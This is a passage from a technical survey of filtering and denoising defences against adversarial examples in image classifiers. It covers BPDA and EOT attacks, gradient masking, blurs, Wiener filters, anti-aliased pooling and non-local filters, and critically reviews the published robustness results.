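Other filters do block gradients. Reducing an image's bit depth, for example, rounds each pixel to one of a few levels. A small change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD's steps leave the image unchanged.

Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, gets around this by using the real filter in one direction only. In the simplest version, the attacker

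1. runs the current image $x^t$ through the real filter and the classifier, and computes the loss;
2. works backwards from the loss as far as the filter's output, $u = g(x^t)$;
3. treats the gradient at $u$ as though it were the gradient at $x^t$, skipping the filter's own derivative;
4. takes an ordinary PGD step, projects back within the perturbation bound, and repeats.

In symbols, the attacker uses

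$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y)\big|_{x = x^t} \approx \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\big|_{u = g(x^t)}.$$

This amounts to replacing $J_g$ with the identity matrix, a reasonable guess for a denoiser because its output should be similar to its input. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

If the filter changes its input a lot, the attacker needs a better stand-in, which can be a smooth function that roughly imitates the filter or a small network trained to do so. The same method works for a filter at any layer, including one applied to hidden activations. The stand-in must replace the real filter only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack was far less effective or failed outright.

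When a filter runs a long optimisation loop, gradients can vanish or explode as they pass back through it. An attacker can use BPDA to skip the loop on the backward pass, or can search only among inputs that the filter $g$ leaves unchanged, writing $x = h(z)$ for some differentiable $h$ with $g(h(z)) = h(z)$.

A filter's measured effectiveness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. The version of feature squeezing that Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested in *Feature Squeezing* filters pixels rather than hidden activations, using bit-depth reduction, a median filter and non-local means. The attacks were not designed to account for the filters. On CIFAR-10, a 2 by 2 median filter raised average accuracy over eleven attacks from about 2% to 77%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 89.3%. Accuracy was 83–88% under the Carlini–Wagner attacks but only 38% under FGSM. Carlini–Wagner attacks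 search for the smallest change that causes an error, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that such examples tend to lie very near the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can undo them. That is probably only part of the explanation, because Xu and colleagues had tuned the attacks to produce confident errors.

They did not recommend using any of these filters alone. They described a counter-attack on 1-bit rounding in which the attacker sets every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, so that an image that looks plain grey rounds to any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. Athalye and colleagues later bypassed bit-depth reduction using BPDA with the identity function.

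What Xu and colleagues did propose was a detector. It compares the class probabilities $p$ before and after each filter,

$$\text{score} = \max_j \big\| p(x) - p(g_j(x)) \big\|_1,$$

and rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold that at most 5% of clean training images exceed. It caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, again with attackers who did not know about it.

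BPDA alone is not enough to attack a detector, because the attacker has to change the label and also keep the detector's score low. Tramèr and colleagues did both against a related detector, which compared a network's outputs on an image with its outputs on noisy copies. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match those of a clean image from another class, averaging over the noise. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector never caught it. Islam and colleagues' transformer attack matched a hidden activation instead of the logits, which leaves a filter at that layer with nothing to remove.

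### Random filters

A filter that makes random choices gives a different gradient each time it runs. A step that works for one random draw may fail on the next, so plain PGD doesn't move steadily toward an adversarial example.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the filter's randomness before each step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_r(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(g_{r_i}(x)), y).$$

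An attacker can apply the defender's own averaging argument to the gradient. Averaging over 40 independent draws shrinks the gradient's random part about sixfold and leaves the consistent part unchanged. Restarting the attack 40 times is no substitute, because each attempt still follows noisy gradients. Averaging can also help against deterministic defences with very jagged loss surfaces, as it did against k-winners-take-all, an activation function that keeps only a layer's largest values.

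Breaking total variation minimisation required both EOT and BPDA. The filter drops random pixels and reconstructs the image by fitting the remaining pixels while keeping the total difference between neighbouring pixels small. Chuan Guo and co-authors had tested it on ImageNet alongside four other image transformations, and the strongest of the five kept over 60% accuracy under attack. They credited much of this to randomness that the attacker could not predict. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to average over the randomness and BPDA to handle the reconstruction, and reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation size in the original tests. On CIFAR-10, a BPDA attack reduced accuracy with total variation minimisation to 0.4%.

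That last figure comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), who used it as a baseline in *ME-Net*. Their own defence also drops random pixels, but fills the gaps differently. It treats the image as a matrix and looks for a reconstruction of low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns account for most of it. Most CIFAR-10 images need fewer than five such patterns to capture 90% of their energy. One version of ME-Net discards the small singular values of the masked image (USVT, for universal singular value thresholding). The main version minimises the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm, while staying close to the pixels that remain:

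$$\min_{\hat M} \|\hat M\|_* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat M_{ij} \approx X_{ij} \text{ for every kept pixel } (i,j).$$

The evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. Under 1,000 steps of BPDA on CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 8/255$, an adversarially trained ME-Net kept 52.8% accuracy, compared with 45.0% for the same network adversarially trained without the filter. Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks for ME-Net, but both were weaker than plain BPDA, leaving accuracy at 62.5% and 74.7%.

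None of these attacks averaged over the random masks. Tramèr and colleagues added that step, with 40 masks per gradient:

| ME-Net version | Yang and colleagues | BPDA, repeated by Tramèr and colleagues | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| USVT, normal training | – | 35% | 15% |
| USVT, adversarial training | 51.9% | 50% | 32% |
| Nuclear norm, normal training | 40.8% | – | 13% |
| Nuclear norm, adversarial training | 52.8% | – | not tested |

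Nobody in this exchange retested the 52.8% model. Tramèr and colleagues had no trained copy, and training one would have taken about ten years of processor time. The two reconstruction methods gave similar results everywhere else, so this model's accuracy would probably have fallen to about 32% as well. The same architecture reaches 40-odd per cent with adversarial training alone, so the filter made the network less robust. This is probably because ME-Net's adversarial training used BPDA without averaging, so the network learned to resist an attack that was too weak.

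Training on masked and reconstructed images did make the network itself slightly more robust. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the filter from the normally trained USVT model and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack has failed for lack of useful gradients:

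- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. Iterative attacks should be stronger, so the iterative attack is probably stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. Any classifier should fail then, since the attacker could swap in a different picture.
- Random sampling within the bound finds adversarial examples that gradients missed.
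- A much larger bound gives the attacker little or no extra success.

Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of binary digits, is an example of the second. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 80% under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% when the adversarial examples came from another network. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%.

Passing these tests is little evidence that a defence is robust. ME-Net without adversarial training kept 91.8% accuracy under a transferred PGD attack and 40.8% under white-box BPDA. The white-box attack did more damage, as it should, but a stronger attack could still remove most of the remaining accuracy. Black-box attacks that query the model repeatedly struggle against randomised defences, so their failure against ME-Net was also weak evidence of robustness.

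Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 because researchers often tuned their attacks badly or ran too few steps. It combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, the third searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Combining the results matters because if two attacks each fool a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% against either one alone but 0% against both.

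AutoAttack makes results comparable, but it isn't tailored to the filter being tested. If the filter rounds its input, the three gradient-based attacks have no useful gradients to follow, which leaves only Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A variant for randomised defences averages gradients, but no variant builds a differentiable approximation of an unfamiliar filter. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied.

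### Compression as a filter

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found both outcomes. They compressed and reconstructed ImageNet photographs, mostly with neural networks trained for compression, before classifying them. One model, Hyperprior, is designed for low distortion, meaning a reconstruction close to the original. Another, CRDR, has an adjustable setting for realism, meaning how much its outputs resemble natural images in general. At high realism, it replaces detail lost in compression, such as leaf texture, with plausible new detail.

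Accuracy with a 50-layer classifier, ten PGD steps and $\epsilon$ = 4 out of 255 was as follows:

| | No attack | Attack ignores the compressor | True gradients | BPDA with a trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 47.6% |

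The compressor Hyperprior is a clear example of gradient masking. Attacks using its true gradients did no damage, while attacks that ignored the compressor worked better, and those using a stand-in network trained to imitate it worked almost perfectly. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers, the attack did about as well as with the real ones.

For CRDR, the true gradients gave the stronger attack, as they should if they are informative, but ten steps were too few. On a subset of 5,000 images, high-realism CRDR kept 36.1% after 10 steps, 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. The decline slowed, so some of the robustness looks real. The low-realism setting kept only 7.7% after 400 steps. Räber and colleagues attribute the difference to realism and argue that it does not work by masking gradients. Their measurements of the loss surface support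 the narrower claim that realism adds no masking. The surface was equally rough at both settings, but about six times rougher than without the compressor, so both settings may mask gradients to some extent.

CRDR's practical value is doubtful. Against a ten-step attack it seemed slightly better than an adversarially trained network, with 35.9% against 33.2%, but that comparison came before the longer attacks. When Räber and colleagues put it in front of eleven already robust classifiers, it reduced the accuracy of every one.

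### Reading a robustness figure

Before taking a filter's robust accuracy at face value, check:

- whether the attacker's gradients went through the filter, or only through the network without it;
- for a filter that rounds, sorts or thresholds, whether anyone tried BPDA, and with what stand-in;
- for a random filter, how many draws went into each gradient;
- whether accuracy had stopped falling as the number of steps grew, and whether it reaches zero at a large enough bound;
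- whether any black-box or one-step attack did better than the main one;
- how the same network does under an equally strong attack when adversarially trained without the filter;
- if the filtered network was adversarially trained too, whether the training attack took the filter and its randomness into account.

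## Blurring feature maps

A blur replaces each value in a feature map with a weighted average of the values around it. It is the easiest of the filters to test because an attacker can differentiate through it exactly, without BPDA or EOT. It is also simple enough that one can calculate by hand how much of an attack it removes.

### Frequency response

For a row of values $v$ and a kernel $h$, the blurred row is

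$$(h * v)(i) = \sum_u h(u)\, v(i-u).$$

A three-value mean has $h(-1) = h(0) = h(1) = 1/3$. A Gaussian kernel has $h(u)$ proportional to $e^{-u^2/2s^2}$, so near neighbours get more weight than distant ones, and a larger $s$ gives a wider blur. On a feature map, the sum runs over rows and columns, and the blur usually acts on each channel separately.

If $v$ is a wave $\cos(\omega i)$ and the kernel is symmetric, the blur returns the same wave multiplied by

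$$\hat h(\omega) = \sum_u h(u)\cos(\omega u),$$

which is the kernel's frequency response. At $\omega = 0$ the wave is constant. At $\omega = \pi$ it changes sign at every step, which is the fastest variation a grid can hold. The three-value mean has the response $(1 + 2\cos\omega)/3$. This equals 1 for a constant row, 0 for a wave that repeats every three values, and $-1/3$ for the alternating pattern, which comes out a third as large with its signs flipped. The response of a Gaussian is roughly $e^{-s^2\omega^2/2}$, which falls steadily but never reaches zero.

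Blurring with a $k$ by $k$ mean filter divides the variance of independent noise by $k^2$. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) proved that the same rate holds for a broad class of low-pass kernels in a network's first layer, so doubling the kernel's width cuts the noise energy to about a quarter. An adversarial perturbation need not shrink at this rate, because an attacker does not have to use random noise.

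### The worst case for a linear filter

Write the blur as a matrix $H$ acting on the feature values $v$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the filter's output. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the features, the loss changes, to first order, by

$$g^\top H\delta = (H^\top g)^\top \delta.$$

Each entry of $\delta$ multiplies one entry of $H^\top g$. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the best choice is $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(H^\top g)$, and so

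$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} g^\top H \delta = \epsilon\, \|H^\top g\|_1.$$

Without the filter, the maximum would be $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. For a symmetric kernel, $H^\top$ is the same blur as $H$ except at the edges, so the attacker only has to blur the gradient and take the signs of the result. The defence therefore helps only as much as the blur reduces $\|g\|_1$, regardless of how rough an ordinary perturbation looks.

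Suppose $n$ values are arranged in a circle, with $n$ even, and blurred with the three-value mean. If the gradient $g$ alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, every entry of the blurred gradient has size $1/3$, and the largest loss change falls from $\epsilon n$ to $\epsilon n/3$. If every entry of $g$ is $+1$, the blur does not change the gradient, and the largest loss change stays at $\epsilon n$.

Real gradients mix constant and alternating parts. For $g_i = a + b(-1)^i$, the largest loss change is $\epsilon n \max(|a|, |b|)$ without the blur and $\epsilon n \max(|a|, |b|/3)$ with it. When $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the blur halves the largest loss change. A wider blur would not reduce it further, because blurring leaves the constant part of the gradient unchanged.

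The formula is a first-order estimate that assumes the attacker can set feature values directly. If the attacker can change only pixels, the maximum becomes $\epsilon\|J^\top H^\top g\|_1$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The smooth part of the gradient still passes through the blur.

### How later layers undo a blur

So far $g$ has been fixed, but a network trained with the blur in place will have a different gradient. Suppose the next layer is linear and would have learned the weights $W_0$ without the blur. If $H$ has an inverse, training can arrive at $W = W_0H^{-1}$ instead. The layer then computes $W_0H^{-1}Hv = W_0v$, as though the blur were not there. The gradient at the filter's output becomes $H^{-\top}g_0$, where $g_0$ is the gradient in the unblurred network, and the attacker's version of it is

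$$H^\top H^{-\top} g_0 = g_0.$$

The attack is back at full strength. For the three-value mean and the alternating pattern, undoing the blur just means multiplying by $-3$.

Training favours undoing the blur whenever fine detail helps to classify clean images. Whether the network can do so depends on the filter's frequency response. The three-value mean completely removes the wave that repeats every three values, and no later layer can recover it. A Gaussian removes no frequency completely, as Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) point out in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, but a wide one almost removes the highest frequencies. With $s = 1$ it shrinks the alternating pattern to about 1.4% of its size, so a later layer needs weights about 70 times larger to restore it. With $s = 2$ the weights would need to be nearly 200 million times larger, and rounding errors would swamp the pattern before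 a later layer could restore it. So a network can probably learn to undo a narrow Gaussian blur but not a wide one, which also reduces accuracy more.

Differentiating through a blur can produce an attack that works only when the blur is present. In tests reported in *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018), images made against a network with a smoothing filter on its input could fool that network but fail on the unfiltered one. Optimising against both networks at once produced images that fooled both, which helps an attacker who doesn't know whether there is a filter.

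### BlurNet

*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) blurs feature maps to defend against Robust Physical Perturbations, an attack that computes black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign. The attacker can make large changes, but only to the area the stickers cover. The classifier had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and distinguished 18 kinds of American road sign. The attack tests used 40 photographs of stop signs, so each photograph accounts for 2.5 percentage points in the results.

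The frequency spectrum of a stickered sign looked much like that of a clean one. In the first layer's feature maps, however, the stickers caused sharp spikes, and a 5 by 5 blur flattened them. Raju and Lipasti then made stickers against the plain network and tried them on copies with a blur added:

| Blur | Accuracy on clean stop signs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 3 by 3 on the input | 100% | 87.5% |
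| 5 by 5 on the input | 100% | 67.5% |
| 3 by 3 on first-layer maps | 100% | 65% |
| 5 by 5 on first-layer maps | 87.5% | 17.5% |

They concluded that filtering features works better than filtering pixels, but the comparison may not be quite fair. If the first layer were purely linear and moved one pixel at a time, blurring before or after it would give the same result away from the edges, because the order of two convolutions doesn't matter. The difference must therefore come from the step that sets negative values to zero, or from a first layer that skips pixels. If the layer skips pixels, a 5 by 5 blur on the feature map covers a wider patch of the image than a 5 by 5 blur on the pixels, and some of the benefit comes from that extra width.

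A fixed blur also made the network less confident, so Raju and Lipasti tried to make training produce smooth feature maps. One version kept a blur layer but learned its weights, with a penalty on the largest weight that pushes the weights towards equality. The others had no blur layer, and added a penalty on the first layer's feature maps $F$ to the training loss. Total variation sums the differences between neighbouring values:

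$$TV(F) = \sum_{i,j} |F_{i+1,j} - F_{i,j}| + |F_{i,j+1} - F_{i,j}|.$$

Tikhonov regularisation penalises the size of a transformed feature map, $\|LF\|_2$. In the first version, $L = I - L_{avg}$ subtracts a moving average, leaving only fine detail, so the penalty applies to high frequencies. In the second, $L$ is the pseudoinverse of a difference matrix, which acts as a smoothing operator. Why this should help is less clear, because penalising smoothed output would seem to discourage slow variation rather than fast.

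In the white-box tests, the attacker had the full trained network and tried each of the 17 wrong classes as a target. The success rates below are for the attacker's best target. The adaptive attack on the blur layers restricted the stickers to low frequencies. The adaptive attack on the penalised networks added the defender's penalty to the attacker's loss.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | Adaptive attack |
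|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | – |
| 3 by 3 blur layer | 86.3% | 55% | 52.5% |
| 5 by 5 blur layer | 86.3% | 47.5% | 75% |
| 7 by 7 blur layer | 87% | 30% | 20% |
| Total variation | 85.6% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Tikhonov, fine detail | 84.5% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Tikhonov, pseudoinverse | 83.6% | 35% | 45% |

Low-frequency stickers beat the 5 by 5 blur, which is consistent with the linear calculation, but they were also nearly three times as large as the ordinary stickers. They did worse than the ordinary attack against the 7 by 7 blur until Raju and Lipasti narrowed the frequency range further, which raised the success rate to 35%.

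Total variation appears to be the most robust of these defences, and the paper calls it the truly robust option, but the attack on it may have missed some adversarial examples. Against the first Tikhonov penalty, the adaptive attack succeeded far more often than the plain attack and used smaller perturbations on average, so the plain attack had missed some there. An adversarially trained network did about as well as total variation, with the same kind of attack succeeding on 27.5% of images rather than 20%, a difference of three photographs.

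When Raju and Lipasti replaced the stickers with ordinary PGD, run for ten steps with $\epsilon$ = 8/255, the attack succeeded on 100% of the images against every variant. A blur can spread out the local spike that a sticker makes, but PGD can change every pixel, so it can build patterns that vary slowly across the whole sign. Raju and Lipasti concluded that defences should target restricted classes of attack, which is reasonable if the attacker is restricted.

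### Which layer to blur

Raju and Lipasti blurred only the first layer's output because blurring later layers reduced accuracy. They found that the second layer's feature maps for a clean stop sign had almost as much energy at high frequencies as at low ones. Blurring at that layer removes information that the classifier needs.

Kernels in later layers respond to increasingly specific patterns, so a feature map may be near zero except at a few positions. A single spike contains every frequency equally, and a 3 by 3 mean cuts its height to a ninth. Later maps also have coarser grids. If two layers each keep every second position, neighbouring values lie four pixels apart in the image, and the outer values of a 5 by 5 blur are 16 pixels apart, half the width of a CIFAR-10 image. At that scale, the blur mixes up the positions of an object's parts.

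Blurring feature maps reduces accuracy least in the early layers, but later layers can amplify any adversarial perturbation that the blur doesn't remove.

### The Wiener filter

A Gaussian blur weakens high frequencies whether or not they contain noise. The Wiener filter instead chooses a separate gain $G$ for each frequency. If the signal has power $S$ at that frequency and uncorrelated noise has power $N$, the expected squared error after filtering is

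$$(1-G)^2 S + G^2 N.$$

The first term is lost signal and the second is surviving noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$G = \frac{S}{S+N}.$$

A frequency keeps 90% of its amplitude if it has nine times as much signal as noise, and 10% if the ratio is reversed. However, the defender needs to know $N$ in advance.

Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, found a setting in which $N$ seemed predictable. They attacked two semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The perturbations had a grid-shaped pattern in their frequency spectrum for one network, ICNet, and a box-shaped pattern for the other, FCN. Each network's pattern was much the same for every image and attack they tried, and ICNet's changed with the method used to resize its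 feature maps. The attack's gradients pass through those resizing steps, which probably affect the perturbation.

Kapoor and colleagues computed the gain at each frequency from pairs of clean and attacked training images, averaged it over 2,975 images, and applied the resulting filter to the input pixels. They scored the networks by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions for a class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. On clean images, ICNet scored 67% and FCN 48%. On attacked images, the filter recovered about 6 points for ICNet and 3 for FCN, and it lowered scores on clean images by half a point. A filter built from one attack did slightly better, recovering 8 points for ICNet, so the pattern carried over to attacks that were not used to build the filter.

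Most of these attacks did not take the filter into account. In the one white-box test, a 20-step BPDA attack on ICNet, the Wiener filter did better than the other single filters. However, the Wiener filter is a fixed linear map, so an attack using exact gradients would have been a better test. A more basic problem is that $N$ describes attacks on the unfiltered network. An attacker who knows $G$ can move the perturbation to frequencies where $G$ is close to 1, and the defender's estimate of $N$ would then be out of date.

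### Downsampling without aliasing

Most convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by keeping every second value in each direction. If a row alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, this leaves $+1, +1, +1, \dots$, so the fastest possible pattern becomes a constant one, which no later blur can remove. This effect, called aliasing, occurs for every wave that repeats in fewer than four values, and it can turn a high-frequency perturbation into a low-frequency one.

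Blurring a feature map before downsampling weakens its high frequencies, while FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling, introduced by Grabinski and colleagues, removes them. FLC pooling takes the Fourier transform of each feature map, discards the upper half of the frequencies in each direction, and transforms the rest back into a map with half the width and height. Because the discarded frequencies are set to exactly zero, later layers cannot restore them.

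FLC pooling helped little without adversarial training. It raised an 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 7.15% to 10.00% at $\epsilon$ = 1/255, an eighth of the usual bound. Grabinski and colleagues had not expected a larger gain, and argued that correct downsampling must be combined with adversarial training.

They used the cheap kind of adversarial training, on one-step FGSM examples. This often ends in catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist FGSM and loses its resistance to everything else. The results at $\epsilon$ = 8/255 were:

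| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.81% | 90.37% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Standard, training stopped early | 82.88% | 61.71% | 11.82% | 3.76% |
| Blur before downsampling | 86.24% | 78.36% | 1.33% | 0.06% |
| FLC pooling | 84.81% | 58.25% | 38.41% | 36.69% |

The jump from 0% to 37% mostly measures whether training collapsed. On CIFAR-100, where none of the networks collapsed, FLC pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.13% to 15.40%, while the blur reached 12.43%. Full PGD training on CIFAR-10 did slightly better than FLC pooling, with 40.35% robust accuracy against 38.41%, but took 115 seconds per pass through the data instead of 35. (The comparison labels both figures as AutoAttack results, but 38.41% is the PGD figure.)

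Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, repeated the FGSM training with three random seeds. They also modified the filter, because cutting off frequencies abruptly causes ringing, faint ripples beside every edge. Their version fades the frequencies out with a smooth window before the cut. Accuracy under PGD, with standard deviations across seeds, was as follows:

| Network | Standard | FLC pooling | With smooth window |
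|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.1 ± 14.9% | 32.2 ± 0.7% | 32.7 ± 0.6% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 23.4 ± 16.4% | 29.7 ± 11.8% | 37.6 ± 0.2% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 32.5 ± 0.4% | 33.2 ± 0.2% | 33.2 ± 0.1% |

The large deviations suggest that some runs collapsed, including at least one with FLC pooling. In the last row, where standard downsampling was stable, the filters added less than a point. Alias-free downsampling therefore seems mainly to make low-compute adversarial training reliable. Without adversarial training, neither version kept more than 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet under an iterative attack at $\epsilon$ = 1/255.

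As the linear calculation predicts, AutoAttack's perturbations contained a lot of fine detail when they targeted the standard network, but altered the image's overall structure when they targeted the network with FLC pooling.

### A first layer that filters noise

A first layer with large kernels can learn to act as a blur. Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025), in *First Line of Defense*, replaced the first layer of several classifiers with what they call an adversarial noise filter. In ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10, they enlarged the kernels from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, increased their number from 16 to 256, and followed the layer with max pooling over 5 by 5 windows. They trained the classifiers on clean images only.

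At $\epsilon$ = 1/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.41% to 55.14%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.26% to 83.09%. FLC pooling, also without adversarial training, scored 8.48% in the same comparison. The supplement to an earlier version, *First line of defense* (2024), gives results for larger bounds:

| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard first layer, AutoAttack | 11.40% | 0.06% | 0.00% | – |
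| Noise-filtering layer, AutoAttack | 55.23% | 27.12% | 2.97% | 0.00% |
| Noise-filtering layer, PGD | 60.23% | 36.79% | 11.02% | 0.85% |

The layer makes the network harder to fool with tiny perturbations, but the effect is gone by the bound that most CIFAR-10 studies use. Suresh and colleagues describe it as better than adversarial training, based on a comparison with an FGSM-trained ResNet-20 that scored 36.47% at 1/255. This is a weak baseline, since the FGSM-trained network with FLC pooling, though much larger, scored 80.63% at the same bound and was also more accurate on clean images.

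On ImageNet the layer gave no robustness by itself, so Suresh and colleagues combined it with one-step adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 was 52.95%, compared with 1.05% for the same training with a standard first layer. The standard network still scored 42.36% under FGSM, so it had probably undergone catastrophic overfitting. The comparison is again better evidence about the stability of training than about filtering.

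It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from smoothing. Under PGD at 1/255, the large kernels alone raised ResNet-20's accuracy from 27.22% to 45.54%, and max pooling alone raised it to 45.37%. Max pooling is a nonlinear filter and a poor filter for random noise. In Kim and colleagues' tests, networks with average pooling were more accurate on noisy images than those with max pooling across all five datasets.

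Suresh and colleagues' main evidence for denoising is a signal-to-noise score, which was about four times higher after the first block of layers in the modified network. The score compares the change in the features with the brightness of the input image rather than with the size of the features, so a layer that produced smaller numbers would score better even if it removed no noise.

Their supplement also shows that accuracy under random noise is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 8/255, a version with 5 by 5 kernels was 85.2% accurate and one with 15 by 15 kernels was 81.5% accurate. Under PGD at $\epsilon$ = 4/255 the order reversed, with accuracies of 2.9% and 11.0%. PGD's perturbations also adapted to the defence. They were strongest at high frequencies against the standard network but concentrated at very low frequencies against the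 noise-filtering layer.

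## Median, bilateral and non-local filters

A blur gives each neighbour a fixed weight, whatever its value. The output of median, bilateral and non-local filters depends on how the values compare with each other. These filters can discard outliers or average only similar values, so they keep edges in photographs that a blur would smear. But an attacker who changes the values also changes how the filter treats them.

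### Median filters

A median filter replaces each value in a feature map with the middle value of a small window $\Omega(i)$ around it, one channel at a time:

$$y_i = \mathrm{median}\{x_j : j \in \Omega(i)\}.$$

In a 3 by 3 window, the median is the fifth of the nine values in order of size. Take a window containing 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, with a median of 5 and a mean of about 4.8. If an attacker replaces the four smallest values with 1,000, the mean rises to about 448, but the median rises only to 7. The median stays within the range of the five clean values, however large the four false ones are. If the attacker replaces a fifth value with 1,000, the median becomes 1,000.

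The median filter's guarantee holds only if the attacker changes a limited number of values, though each change can be any size. The usual attacks change every pixel a little, and so change practically every activation. If all nine values in a 3×3 window shift by the same amount, the median shifts by that amount too, as the mean would.

The attacker can shift the median without moving all nine values in the same direction. In a flat window, where every value is $v$, raising five values by $\epsilon$ and lowering the other four by $\epsilon$ moves the median to $v + \epsilon$ but moves the mean by only $\epsilon/9$. A median filter can therefore be worse than a mean filter against a perturbation that covers the whole window. It is also slightly worse against independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, which it reduces to about $0.41\sigma$, compared with $0.33\sigma$ for the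 mean.

A sticker on a road sign affects fewer activations, but they lie next to each other, so a window can fall entirely within the affected region and contain no clean values. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly against isolated spikes.

### Bilateral filters and non-local means

A bilateral filter takes a weighted average over the window, with more weight on values similar to the one in the centre:

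$$y_i = \frac{\sum_{j\in\Omega(i)} f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j}{\sum_{j\in\Omega(i)} f(x_i,x_j)}, \qquad f(x_i,x_j) = e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The classical version also reduces the weight of values that are further away on the grid. In a row that crosses an edge, such as 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, a three-value mean turns the two values at the edge into 3.3 and 6.7. A bilateral filter with $\sigma = 1$ gives values on the far side of the edge a relative weight of $e^{-50}$, so the edge stays sharp. But it also preserves a lone spike of 10 among zeros, which a median filter would remove, because none of the neighbours is close to the spike in value.

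Non-local means uses the same formula but sums over every position in the feature map. Here $x_i$ is the vector of all channel values at position $i$. This vector already summarises a patch of the image, so the filter can compare single positions instead of patches.

Adding the same amount to every position doesn't change the differences between values, so the weights in bilateral and non-local filters stay the same. Both filters then pass the whole change on to the next layer, as a blur would. An attacker can also target the weights by making one part of an image resemble another, so that the filter averages unrelated content.

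### From non-local means to self-attention

Self-attention, the operation that lets transformers mix information between image patches or words, is a close relative of non-local means. To see this, expand the squared distance in the Gaussian weight:

$$e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2} = e^{-\|x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}\; e^{-\|x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}\; e^{x_i^\top x_j/\sigma^2}.$$

The first factor is the same for every $j$, so it cancels when the filter divides by the sum of the weights. If all the vectors have the same length, the second factor cancels as well. This leaves

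$$y_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{x_i^\top x_j/\sigma^2}}{\sum_l e^{x_i^\top x_l/\sigma^2}}\; x_j.$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Self-attention is a non-local filter that computes the same kind of average with a learned measure of similarity. It multiplies the vectors by learned matrices to get a query for position $i$ and a key and a value for each position $j$, and sets $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each key. In *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) derive the same formula from a statistical method for estimating a function from scattered samples, again assuming keys of equal length.

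Xie and colleagues built non-local means into a convolutional network in two forms. Their Gaussian version learns the queries and keys but averages the original feature vectors, so each output channel is still a filtered copy of the matching input channel. The other version uses the plain dot product $x_i^\top x_j$ as the weight and divides by the number of positions $N$. It has nothing to learn, and it simplifies to

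$$y_i = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j x_j^\top\Big)\, x_i.$$

The matrix in brackets is the same for every position and records which channels tend to be active together. Multiplying by it strengthens combinations of channels that are common across the image and weakens rare ones. This would suppress activations with an unusual mix of channels, but not ones that resemble those in the rest of the image.

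### The denoising block

The filter $D$ sits inside a block that computes

$$z = x + W D(x).$$

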